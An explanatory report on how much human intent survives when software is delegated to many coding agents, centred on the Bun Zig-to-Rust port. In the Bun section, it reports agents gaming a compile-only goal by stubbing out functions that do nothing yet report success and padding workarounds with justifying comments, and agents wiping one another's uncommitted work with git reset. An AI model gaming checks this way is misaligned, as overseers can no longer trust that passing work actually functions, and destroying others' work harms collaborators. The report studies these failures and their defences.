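# How much human intent survives when software work is delegated to many AI agents

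## How people hand software work to many agents at once

Coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Since about 2025, developers have also used them in groups. One person writes down what a program should do, starts dozens of agents on it at once, and relies on automatic checks to judge the result. That person's intent is everything they want from the work, including what the instructions only imply and what nobody wrote down. This report is about how much of that intent survives in the finished program.

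Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers" from a list, wanting to keep each customer's newest record. The list is sorted from oldest to newest and has two records for Ana Ruiz under the same email address, one from 2019 with her old street address and one from 2025 with her current one. The agent writes a short program with pandas, a library for handling tables of data. By default, the pandas command for dropping duplicates keeps the first occurrence, so the program keeps Ana's 2019 record and deletes the 2025 one. The program still passes both of its tests, which check that no email address appears twice in the new list and that every customer on the old list still appears.

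The program kept the oldest record because of a default setting and the order of the rows, not because anyone chose that result. Changing the setting from "first" to "last" would have given the owner what she wanted, and the same two tests would have passed. Another option drops every record that has a duplicate. It would have removed Ana entirely and failed the second test, so the tests could detect that error but not the one that occurred. Lahiri (2026) gives a similar example with numbers in *Intent Formalization*. A program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it may drop both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

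### The tools and their names

The programmer Willison describes an agent in *What is agentic engineering?* as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The software sends a language model a request and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model makes, and feeds the results back for the next round. A coding agent has a tool that executes code, so it can write a function, run it, read any error message and try again.

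A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. A regression is a failure, after a change, of behaviour that worked before it. Compilers, tests and scripts that compare the outputs of two programs are all checks, meaning tools that evaluate the work automatically.

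A repository stores the code and its past versions. GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. The system records each commit's author and time. Developers usually commit to a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so that unfinished work doesn't affect the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another, and colleagues can use it to raise problems before the merge. Continuous integration automatically builds the software and runs its tests whenever somebody commits a change.

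All of this machinery predates coding agents and developed on the assumption that a person wrote the change and another person might well read it.

### The usual loop

Two AI companies have published accounts of large projects done this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built a product over five months with agents writing every line, including the tests and documentation. Anthropic has published a guide to migrations, which move an existing program into another programming language. The guide draws on projects that include a million-line port of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit. These accounts are good evidence of how people organize the work, but weaker evidence of how well it turns out, because both companies sell the agents they describe.

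The work starts with a specification, a written statement of what the software must do, which may consist of ordinary sentences, rules, examples or formal logic. In a migration, the old program serves as a reference implementation, meaning that the new program must do whatever the old one does. A migration also needs a rulebook for how the agents should do the job, such as which construct in the new language should replace each construct in the old. Anthropic advises people to spend most of their own hours at this stage, writing the rulebook and testing it on a few files whose translations they then discard.

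The next step is to divide the work into tasks. In a migration, a map of which files depend on which others determines the order and the batches. A person, a lead agent or a script can keep track of the plan and hand out the tasks. Anthropic offers such scripts, written by the agent itself, for jobs such as a 500-file migration. It notes that a ready-made command in the same product splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents. Agents can also work without a coordinator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that each claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the later one to pick another.

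Each agent then works in its own copy of the code, so that its edits do not collide with those of other agents. This copy is often a worktree, which Anthropic describes as a separate working directory with its own files and branch that shares the repository's history.

The agent writes code and runs the checks inside its copy. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem and runs the check again, until it passes or progress stops. How often the checks run depends partly on how long they take. Anthropic's guide describes one project that ran the compiler in every agent's loop because compiling took seconds, and another that waited until all the files existed to run it because compiling took minutes.

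Other agents review the output. An adversarial reviewer is an agent with its own context (the text the model has in front of it) whose only task is to find faults in another agent's work. In Anthropic's guide, two of them review each piece of translation, and their disagreements go to a third agent. If the same fault keeps recurring, the person adds a sentence to the rulebook and has the agents regenerate the affected files rather than patching them by hand. On Lopopolo's team, the agents revise a pull request until every agent reviewer is satisfied.

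The change then merges into the main version and eventually reaches users. Lopopolo reports that people may review pull requests but don't have to, and that agents often merge their own. In Lopopolo's account, few gates block a merge because agents produce far more than people have time to read and corrections take little effort. Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. User complaints feed back into the process as new documentation, rules or tests.

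People who delegate software work to many agents write a good deal at the start, look at results near the end, and watch for recurring failures. They mostly no longer read the code in between.

### Three layers of intent

The shop owner explicitly asked that no customer appear twice. Any competent reader would take the request to imply that the program should leave customers without duplicates alone and not mix one person's street with another's telephone number. She also wanted the newest record, but she didn't say so, and a reader couldn't infer it from the request.

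Quality managers made much the same distinctions long before there were coding agents. ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Requirement*, defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. "Generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. A note adds that satisfying a customer may mean meeting an expectation that is not stated, generally implied or obligatory. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of software that works alongside people, uses only two categories, calling intent explicit if the user states it directly and implicit if the system has to infer it.

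The line between implied and unstated intent depends on what the reader knows. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of the request "Delete old documents to free up space", which tacitly excludes active projects and files that have no backup. An agent can discover which files those are if it looks. It might likewise guess that Ana's newer record is the better one if the repository shows that the shop uses the list to address parcels. But it can't discover the owner's wish if the only trace of it is a remark she made to her brother. Lopopolo makes this point about teams, writing that knowledge in chat threads or people's heads is out of the agent's reach and in practice does not exist for it. The OpenAI team therefore spent much of its effort moving such knowledge into the repository, which turns unstated intent into stated intent one document at a time.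 *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the OpenAI project on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, expresses doubt that this work can be finished, because rules and checks meant to spell out what experienced developers bring to the work "can only go so far".

Intent fidelity is how closely the finished work matches what the person who asked for it wanted on all three layers, including in cases that the tests visible to the agent don't cover.

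### Where intent can drop out

Delegation can go wrong at six steps: writing the specification, reading it, choosing the checks, satisfying them, combining the parts, and reviewing the result.

The shop owner lost hers at the first of these, probably because "newest" seemed too obvious to write. Writing everything down has its own problems. Lopopolo's team tried one very large instruction file but dropped it because it crowded the task out of the model's context, quickly went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a file of roughly a hundred lines that points to other documents.

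When a specification can be read two ways, a human developer would draw on knowledge of the business or ask. Lahiri argues that a language model instead chooses based on patterns in its training data, which contain nothing about the particular user. When many agents work from the same specification, they may choose different readings. For example, the agent that builds the shop's import page may keep the newest record while the agent that builds the monthly clean-up keeps the oldest. Anthropic's guide has translating agents leave a marked comment wherever they cannot translate with confidence, which helps with doubtful passages but doesn't catch those an agent has confidently misread.

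Somebody also has to choose the checks, which determine what counts as done. Carlini spent most of his effort on this because he thought agents would solve the wrong problem unless the verifier was nearly perfect. Lahiri points out that tests cover only finitely many inputs, so they always leave some behaviour unspecified. Agents may also write both the tests and the code, as they did at OpenAI. If an agent takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep the first", it can write that reading into both, and the test will pass even if the person who asked meant something else.

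Code can pass a check and still be wrong in two ways that look alike from outside. Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means satisfying the letter of a check or instruction while missing its purpose. For example, a program might recognise the handful of customers in the test file and return the right rows only for them. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) distinguishes this from code that passes a valid test legitimately but violates something the developer never stated. Ana's lost street is an example of the second kind. Making the shop's two tests harder to cheat would not have saved her 2025 record, so the two failures need different remedies. Researchers can detect some failures of both kinds with held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to judge the finished work, unlike the visible tests it can run as it works.

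Changes that work separately may fail when combined. Version-control systems report a merge conflict when two changes touch the same line or when one person edits a file that another deletes, but not when changes in different files are incompatible. Suppose the owner has noticed the mistake and an agent has set the program to keep the last record. A second agent, working on another file, then reverses the sort order of the customer list so that the newest entries appear at the top of the screen. Each change passes its own tests, but after the merge the program keeps the oldest record again. Carlini ran into this problem at the end of his compiler project, when he had to search for pairs of files that worked independently but failed together.

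Review can also miss faults of this kind. In Anthropic's guide, agent reviewers cite the rule behind every fault they find. This keeps them consistent, but leaves them little to cite when the owner's wish was never made a rule. A human reviewer may know the wish and still miss the fault, because the code relies on a default and the line at fault never mentions "oldest" or "first". Review time is also limited. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says the natural bottleneck on running several agents is how fast he can review their work, though he finds code much quicker to confirm when it began from his own detailed specification.

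A departure from intent that gets past all of this, with no check catching it and no agent reporting it, is a silent deviation.

### Three views on what can carry intent

Some people think strong automatic checks are enough. They would respond to the shop's wrong parcel by adding a rule and a test and having the agents redo the work, without ever reading the program. Anthropic's guide comes close to this view. It says "you don't fix the code", you fix the process that produced it, but it also calls for a great deal of human thought before the agents start.

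Others answer that people must still understand the code, because only someone who understands it will notice choices nobody thought to test. Carlini, who used to find security holes in large companies' products for a living, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves. On this view, someone at the shop needs to know that the command keeps the first record by default.

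The remaining view, Lahiri's, is that someone must formalise the intent, probably with an AI system's help, by turning the request into statements precise enough for a machine to check. For the shop, one such statement would be that the surviving record for each email address is the one with the latest date. Lahiri counts ordinary tests as a lightweight form of this method, so this view overlaps with the first, but it puts more emphasis on getting the statement right and having the user confirm it. A proof can establish that a program meets such a statement for every possible list of customers, but only the owner can say whether the statement is what she meant.

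## The Bun rewrite from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. People download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used about 64 agents at a time to translate it into Rust. The port took 11 days from start to merge and added just over a million lines.

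The main account of the port is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by the person who ran it. Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes the agents, acquired Bun in December 2025, that he and others on the Bun team are Anthropic employees, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also runs on Bun. He therefore had good reason to present the port as a success, and he does, but he also includes his false starts and the code behind several mistakes. The repository is public, so outsiders can check much of his account.

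### What the port had to preserve

Sumner wanted to eliminate a recurring kind of memory bug. A Zig programmer has to write the instructions that release memory, whereas a JavaScript engine reclaims it automatically. Bun has to do both, and its developers kept making mistakes where the two meet. Sometimes the program released memory that another part was still using, released the same memory twice, or leaked memory by never releasing it. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects the first two mistakes. Rust also releases memory automatically when a value goes out of use, which prevents many of the leaks.

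Otherwise Bun was supposed to keep its features, architecture and speed, and Sumner's team still had to be able to maintain the code. Sumner thought the least risky route was a mechanical port that changed as little behaviour as possible, so the 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) became the reference implementation. The test suite could carry over unchanged because it was written in TypeScript rather than Zig and runs against Bun from the outside.

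Few people who delegate software work start with this much of their intent in a form that a machine can run. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue about the port, lists an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well among the conditions for repeating it. Even here, Sumner wanted to keep the old behaviour except where it was a bug, and neither the Zig code nor the tests marked every bug.

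He made two decisions himself before the agents started. The first was to port everything at once, because he had learned from an earlier port, done by hand from Go to Zig, that a gradual one fills the code with temporary connections. The second was to have the Rust follow the Zig line by line where possible. Making it natural Rust could wait until after the release.

### Writing the rulebook

Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into PORTING.md, the rulebook for the port. The Pragmatic Engineer says it is 600 lines long and reprints a few of the rules. One bans Rust's standard modules for files, networking and processes, because Bun handles these itself. Another lets an agent rearrange code to satisfy the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that tracks which code may use a piece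 of memory, but requires a comment so that people comparing the two versions later aren't confused. An agent told only to "rewrite this in Rust" could break either rule and still produce good Rust.

The Zig code didn't state how long each piece of memory should last, but Rust often requires this information. A programmer could work it out only by following the code from where it acquired the memory to where it released it. So Sumner had agents do this for every field of every data structure in the codebase. They proposed a Rust equivalent for each field, two adversarial reviewers checked the proposal, and the results went into a table called LIFETIMES.tsv for other agents to consult. Another round of review checked for conflicts between the table and PORTING.md, and Sumner read both files himself.

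The agents then translated three of the 1,448 Zig files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two reviewers compared it with the Zig and the rulebook, and a fourth agent applied their corrections.

### Agents undoing one another's work

Sumner next started the same loop on all 1,448 files, and it went wrong in about two minutes because the agents were sharing a working folder. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside the uncommitted changes in a folder, whoever made them. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings changes back, and then an agent ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes.

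A programmer working alone runs these commands every day without harm. The rule that agents shouldn't destroy one another's work was so obvious that it hardly counts as an instruction, and a trial on three files was probably too small to show that they would break it.

The usual remedy is a separate worktree for each agent, but Sumner says the repository was so large that this would have filled the disk. Instead, he had Claude change the loop's instructions. Agents could no longer run cargo (Rust's build tool), any slow command, or any git command except one that commits a specific file. When the work resumed, it was safe but slow, so he split it across four worktrees with 16 agents in each.

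The agents were not allowed to run cargo, so they wrote Rust without compiling it. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents read every line before an agent committed it, but none of the code worked yet. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commit history, finds a median of nine seconds between commits, with 73% of the gaps shorter than 30 seconds.

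*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* also tries to separate the human's work from the agents' by time zone. It treats 88 of the 6,755 commits as human decisions because they carry the Pacific time of Sumner's own computer, while the rest carry the universal time of the automated machines. This inference is shaky, since an agent running on his computer would leave the same stamp. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical look at the same repository, assumes that Claude wrote Sumner's commits during the port too. A count of commits would also miss most of what Sumner did, because by his account he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude edit the loops when he saw a problem.

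### "Get all the crates to compile"

The Zig code had compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted the Rust code split into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, and the old code had many. After agents removed them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

The agents worked through the compiler errors one crate at a time. A script ran the compiler once, grouped the errors by file and saved the list, which the 64 agents divided among teams of four. In each team, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the agents ran from midnight until 11:30 the next morning, partly while Sumner and his team slept.

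Sumner had asked for something like "let's get all the crates to compile", and some agents responded by replacing the functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that have the right name and form but don't do the job. For instance, an agent could get a crate to compile by replacing a faulty function for deleting a file with one that does nothing and reports success.

This is specification gaming, though it doesn't require cunning. The instruction was only to make the code compile, and a stub is often the quickest way to do that. A human colleague would have understood that the functions still had to work.

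The agents had also begun writing long comments to explain why their workarounds were acceptable, which made the habit easier to see. Sumner told the adversarial reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, because "the code is wrong — fix the code". He reports that both the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

The rule addressed a symptom, so reviewers could easily enforce it without knowing what the function was for, but it would have let through a stub with a short comment or none. The test suite presumably exposed many of those stubs later, because tests that depend on a function that does nothing tend to fail. However, one placeholder got past both the reviewers and the tests and into the merged program.

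### What the reviewers and the tests added

Sumner kept the agents that reviewed code separate from those that wrote it because he thinks any author, human or model, is biased towards getting its own work accepted. In his example, the reviewer saw only the changed lines, with none of the author's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong.

It found a serious bug in code that compiled. Bun was passing a pipe (a channel for moving data between programs) to a C library to close. The library doesn't close a pipe immediately, but keeps its memory address and finishes a moment later. Rust automatically releases a value when the code that owns it ends, so it released the pipe's memory before the library had finished with it, and the library's clean-up would then have released it a second time. The move to Rust was supposed to prevent this kind of bug, but the compiler couldn't detect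 this one because it doesn't check the C library's code. The agents fixed it by stopping Rust from releasing the pipe, leaving that to the library.

After the crates compiled, agents got the program to start, then its main commands to run, and turned to the tests. When the whole suite first ran under continuous integration, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 still failed. The full suite passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and Windows was the last platform to pass.

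One test failed because of an improvement. It gave Bun a settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep and required Bun to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the whole file without an error. Bun didn't crash, which is what whoever wrote the test wanted, but either the test or the program still had to change before the suite could pass.

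Before merging on 14 May, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running and tried several commands on his own machine. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions (single comparisons between an actual and an expected result). He read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig. For the rest, he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and enforcing the rulebook.

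The model usage up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite, though he says he would never have assigned them to it. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that Anthropic paid less than the public price, which includes its margin. Lockwood objects that the figure seems to leave out the machines that ran the tests, and that agents and Anthropic employees kept working on the code for months after the merge. He reaches a total of nearly $800,000 by supposing a further $10,000 a day, but he presents this as a hypothetical, not an estimate from records.

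### Four regressions

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all of which the team had fixed. He explains four of them and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

The first involves an assertion, a line where a programmer states something that should be true at that point in the program. One assertion in Bun also added a file to the list that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a page while the developer edits it. The assertion then checked the position returned. In simplified form, the Zig was `assert(add(file) == position)`. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so `add(file)` runs every time.

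The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent but runs only in debug builds, which developers use while they work. In a release build, which users get, the compiler removes the whole expression, so Bun never added the file. This broke hot reloading in certain cases for projects using React, a popular library for building web pages, but only in release builds.

Another regression concerned text in UTF-16, an encoding that stores characters in units of two bytes. Suppose a damaged file has five bytes of text after its opening marker, which makes two complete units and one extra byte. Bun's Zig code divided the length by two and rounded down, so it ignored the last byte. The Rust function that replaced it requires an exact fit and stops the program otherwise. A call that used to return a string now crashed Bun, and the fix was to ignore the odd byte again. Probably nobody had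 decided that Bun should ignore a stray byte. The behavior came from how one small helper did its division, but programs that read such files relied on it.

The surviving placeholder was the size of the overflow blocks that Bun uses when its list of long filenames is full. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig code. The Rust code set the size to 64, with a comment saying that this value was a stand-in to be replaced in a later phase, but it was never replaced. The total number of names Bun could hold fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

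Both totals fit a main list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 overflow blocks:

- 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752
- 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

The smaller blocks also made an old bug easier to trigger. An off-by-one error in the Zig code let it write just past the end of the table of blocks, and the agents copied the error into Rust. The Zig version had room for 8.4 million names, so hardly anyone would have reached the end of the table. If they had, the macOS and Linux builds would have written into memory the program didn't own, because Sumner's team had built them without bounds checks. Rust keeps those checks in release builds, so the program would crash instead for a user with 270,273 filenames. A crash is arguably closer to what Sumner wanted from Rust than silent corruption, though it is still a failure for the user.

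An agent had reported the placeholder in a code comment, so it wasn't strictly a silent deviation, but no one acted on the comment. A note in the code is easy to miss in a change of a million lines.

The last of the four was cosmetic. Bun's developers write markers such as `<r>` in messages to control their colour in the terminal. In the Zig version, the compiler replaced these markers before the program filled in details such as package names. The Rust function received the finished message, so it also searched the names for markers. In one command the package names are clickable links, and the code that ends a link finishes with a backslash, which landed right before an `<r>`. The function treated the backslash as part of the marker and printed the "r" as text, so a package called oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

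### Why the checks missed them

The compiler accepted all four because none of them breaks a rule of Rust, and the compiler doesn't compare the new program with the old one. A block size of 64 is as valid in Rust as one of 2,048, and `debug_assert!` exists so that release builds can omit the check.

The tests checked Bun's behaviour only in situations that somebody had thought of. To detect these four mistakes, the tests would have needed to reload a React project in a release build, read a damaged UTF-16 file, load more than 270,000 long filenames, and inspect the exact characters around a link in the terminal. At least some local test runs used debug builds, in which the erased line was still there.

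A million assertions is also less protection than it sounds. The average is about 23 per test, and repeating a comparison raises the count whether or not it tests any new behaviour. Zig's creator, Kelley, points out in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the suite had already failed to catch the bugs that prompted the port.

It's less clear why the reviewing agents missed them. Reviewers in the translation stage could see the Zig code and were told to check that the Rust behaved the same way. Perhaps they didn't look closely at lines that looked the same in both languages. The policy of transcribing the Zig closely made the new code familiar to Sumner's team, but it may also have produced many such lines. The agents did find other differences. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 47 commits on branches devoted to places where the Rust had diverged from the Zig.

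The table below draws on Sumner's account. He doesn't say who first noticed each regression, so the entry for users lists only the regression he connects to real projects.

| Who or what checked the work | Caught | Missed, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | About 16,000 errors after the split into crates | Stubs that compiled but did nothing |
| Bun's test suite | Failures in 972 test files in the first full run | The line erased only in release builds |
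| Reviewing agents | The pipe released too early; stubs and long-winded workarounds, once they had a rule against them | The placeholder block size |
| Sumner | Agents undoing one another's changes; the habit of stubbing | The stray "r" after package names |
| Users, after the merge | The limit on filenames | Anything nobody has reported |

Sumner noticed the recurring failures because he was watching how the agents behaved, and one new instruction then fixed many cases. The four regressions each occurred in a single place and had a different cause, so watching for recurring behavior wouldn't have revealed them.

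### Nineteen regressions and 128 fixed bugs

Sumner compares the 19 regressions with 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the last Zig version but not in the upcoming Rust release. These bugs range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. One of the larger ones leaked about 3 MB of memory every time a program called Bun's bundler. After 2,000 builds in a row, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the attempt, because it was harder to be confident that the fix was right without Rust's automatic clean-up.

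The 128 fixes and 19 regressions aren't directly comparable. The 128 include work the team did after the port, some of which it could have done in Zig. The 19 are the regressions found within eight weeks, when most users were still on the old version. The counts also give a crash on start-up the same weight as a fix to the colour of the help text.

The number of fixes also doesn't show how much of the code Rust's guarantees cover. A programmer can mark code as `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check, such as calls into a C library. Sumner reports about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering roughly 4% of Bun's Rust code. He expects the number to fall, though never to zero, because Bun will keep using C and C++ libraries. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen takes the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver memory safety,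 its stated purpose. That seems too strong, since the compiler checks most of the code and the leaks did go away. But the pipe bug that a reviewer caught shows how the old kind of bug can come back wherever Rust and C code interact.

### After the merge

Sumner writes that on 14 May he was confident enough to merge the port and commit to it, but not to release it. The team put the Rust version out as a canary build, a preview for people willing to try unfinished software, and kept looking for faults. Agents carried out 11 rounds of security review. The team also set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

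Anthropic moved Claude Code to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, checked the program installed on his own computer and found the version number 1.4.0, which Bun hadn't yet released, and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the Rust version was in wide use. It is weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because Claude Code is a single application that uses only some of Bun's features.

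Prisma, a company that hosts applications on Bun, had run into memory leaks in the Zig version and a pool of database connections that couldn't recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version for the same failures before adopting it, and the new version passed. Prisma was in effect checking its own intent, which Bun's test suite had evidently not covered.

Other users were still waiting. Piirainen, a developer who had moved his own projects to Bun, lists several announced release dates that Bun missed. On 24 June Sumner promised version 1.4 for 7 July, on 15 August Bun's own account postponed it to Monday, and that Monday Sumner wrote "let's say tomorrow". Lockwood noted on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. The previous calendar month without one was November 2022, during a six-week gap.

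Lockwood found that the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. He calculated that testing them one after another would take 86 days. Piirainen put the total from all sources at over 5,000 by mid-August, compared with 441 for React. He quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

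The thousands of open pull requests show that agents were proposing changes much faster than the project could accept or reject them, well after the 11 days were over. They don't imply thousands of defects, because agents can open a pull request for little money and nobody has to merge it.

Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The port was probably not the only cause of the delay, because the release also contained a lot of new work. In the release notes, Bun (2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from the test suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. The opening summary mentions the move to Rust in its last sentence, and Willison (2026) wrote the same day that the notes had played it down.

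Version 1.4.1 followed quickly, on 4 September. Its release notes (Bun, 2026) list 202 resolved issues and label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less gave up too early, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents failed with an error. These regressions can't simply be added to Sumner's 19, because the notes don't attribute them to the port and version 1.4 also included a rewrite of large parts of Bun's networking code. On 5 September, Bun released version 1.4.2 to fix two more regressions, at least one of which was introduced in 1.4.1 (Bun, 2026).

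By October the team was also testing a port by comparing its output with the original program's. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a command that checks TypeScript code for type errors, ported from a checker that Microsoft wrote in Go. The port passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Sumner writes that for a program this complex "conformance tests aren't enough", so the team also took 72 well-known open-source projects, deliberately misconfigured them, and ran both the original and the port on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and code. This kind of comparison can cover cases for which nobody has written down the right answer, because the original program supplies it.

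## The view that strong automatic checks can carry intent

People who rely on automatic checks accept that agents make mistakes. They argue that an hour of human attention does more good when spent adding a rule or a test than correcting a line of code, because the rule or test changes what every agent does from then on. Anthropic adds that agents perform best against an objective judge, because they can keep trying for days without a person assessing each attempt.

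The argument also depends on code taking less time and money to produce than it once did. When a port took a team several years, they could not realistically discard it and start over if the rules behind it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic now describes the worst case as deleting the branch and trying again. That seems optimistic about faults that people discover only after a release, but it explains why someone would change the rules and regenerate the code instead of patching it.

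*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by Navan Chauhan, a founding member of the AI team at the security company StrongDM, gives similar advice for bug fixes and other routine work. When a run fails, Chauhan recommends finding the part of the process that let the failure happen, rather than adjusting the prompt until that one run passes. For example, if the agent lacked context, the step that gathers context needs repair, and if the agent passed the tests but broke the program's behaviour, the tests were too weak.

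### Validating the judge

Anthropic's six-step migration method first requires a way to evaluate the old and new programs on equal terms. An existing test suite often can't do this, because many of its tests call functions inside the old program that the new one won't have. Anthropic suggests having Claude identify the tests that only use the program from outside and rewrite them to run against either version. Adversarial agents check that the rewritten tests are as strict as the originals.

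The person then checks the tests. The original program should pass them all, since any test it fails requires something the program never did. If a copy that somebody has broken on purpose also passes, the tests check too little.

Suppose the shop owner has an old program that correctly keeps each customer's newest record, and she wants agents to port it. Her two tests check that no email address appears twice and that no customer disappears, and the old program passes both. She then breaks a copy by changing "last" to "first", so that it keeps the oldest record, and both tests still pass. She now knows, before any agent writes code, that she needs a test for which record is kept.

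She would have learned nothing if she had broken the copy by turning off the removal of duplicates, because the first test would have caught that and the judge would have looked sound. The value of the exercise depends on what she chooses to break. Mutation testing, in which a program makes many small breaks automatically, helps with faults nobody would think of, but not with something people wanted that the old program never did.

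### The six steps

With a judge in place, the agents and the person write three documents. The rulebook is mostly a set of lookup tables if the new program will keep the old structure, and a design document if it won't. The dependency map determines the order of work. The gap inventory lists places where the rulebook's defaults won't be enough, usually because the new language requires something that the old one left implicit. For instance, a Python function can accept any object that has the right methods, while TypeScript requires a declaration of what the object looks like. To write that declaration, someone has to read the codebase and find out which objects are passed to the function. Bun's table of memory lifetimes was such an inventory.

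The second step tests the rules on a small sample. For Bun, one agent translated three files using the rulebook, another translated them the way a senior Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. Anthropic reports that this exposed two critical problems before they could spread to the rest of the port. The comparison works only if the new code follows the old closely enough to read side by side. For a redesign, Anthropic recommends having adversarial reviewers critique the design document, then doing a complete throwaway run.

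In the third step, agents translate everything. A script identifies the remaining work by checking which translated files exist on disk, so the work can stop and resume at any point. This is a very weak test of whether a translation is done, since a file full of stubs would pass, and the later steps have to make up for it.

Those steps are to compile the new program, run it and match its behaviour to the old program's. The agents first work through compiler errors, then crashes in simple trial runs, and finally failures found by the judge. While agents write fixes for this last group, a single process collects the fixes, rebuilds the program once and reruns the affected tests. Failures that recur across many tests are traced back to the rulebook, as are recurring translation faults.

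A port outside Anthropic shows how finding one mistake can help a team find others. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes moving services from the language Go to TypeScript, 116 of which were set up to run the same tests in both versions. Both versions used the same database and message system, so the tests could compare what each one changed there. When something looked wrong, the team wrote a test that passed in Go and failed in TypeScript, then searched for every other place with the same mistake. One such search found services that received field names in one style, like job_key, and sent them back in another, like jobKey.

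The method is good at extending one known case to many others, but a person or a tool has to notice the first one. Bun's erased assertion would have made a good rule for the agents, but nobody knew about it before the merge.

### Krieger's port

Most projects don't have a test suite like Bun's. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and now co-leads Anthropic Labs, didn't have a comparable one when he ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. His team shipped the tool as a single file, which took about eight minutes to build for each platform, or half an hour for a full release. In *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), an onstage conference interview with swyx, Krieger says his younger self would have called such a port a dumb idea.

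Krieger chose seven real-world scenarios to test the port. A small script ran each one on the Python original and the port and compared the results. He counted any change in behaviour as a bug in the port. Each failing scenario got its own agent, and the loop continued until all seven passed.

Krieger also took the advice about repairing the process further than Sumner did. He ran the whole migration, studied the result, revised the rules and workflow, and discarded the code. He did the same with the second version and kept the third. The main part of the port used 27 million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure usage), compared with billions for Bun, so he lost relatively little by discarding an attempt. The finished program has 165,000 lines.

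Seven scenarios can't test much of a program that size, and the port still had faults after it passed them. Krieger had Claude design its own suite of end-to-end tests, run it overnight and fix whatever broke, four nights in a row. Anthropic says this caught small annoyances that "no scenario list would have predicted". The original program's output showed what the correct result was, so the agent only had to think of inputs, as in Bun's later port of a type checker. The final check was to compare every command's output in the two versions.

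The tool now builds in about two seconds and starts six times faster, which is what Krieger wanted from the move. It is less clear how closely the port behaves like the original, because Anthropic gives a count of regressions for Bun but not for this tool. A write-up of Krieger's talk notes that he doesn't specify the checks on stage or establish that the two versions are completely equivalent.

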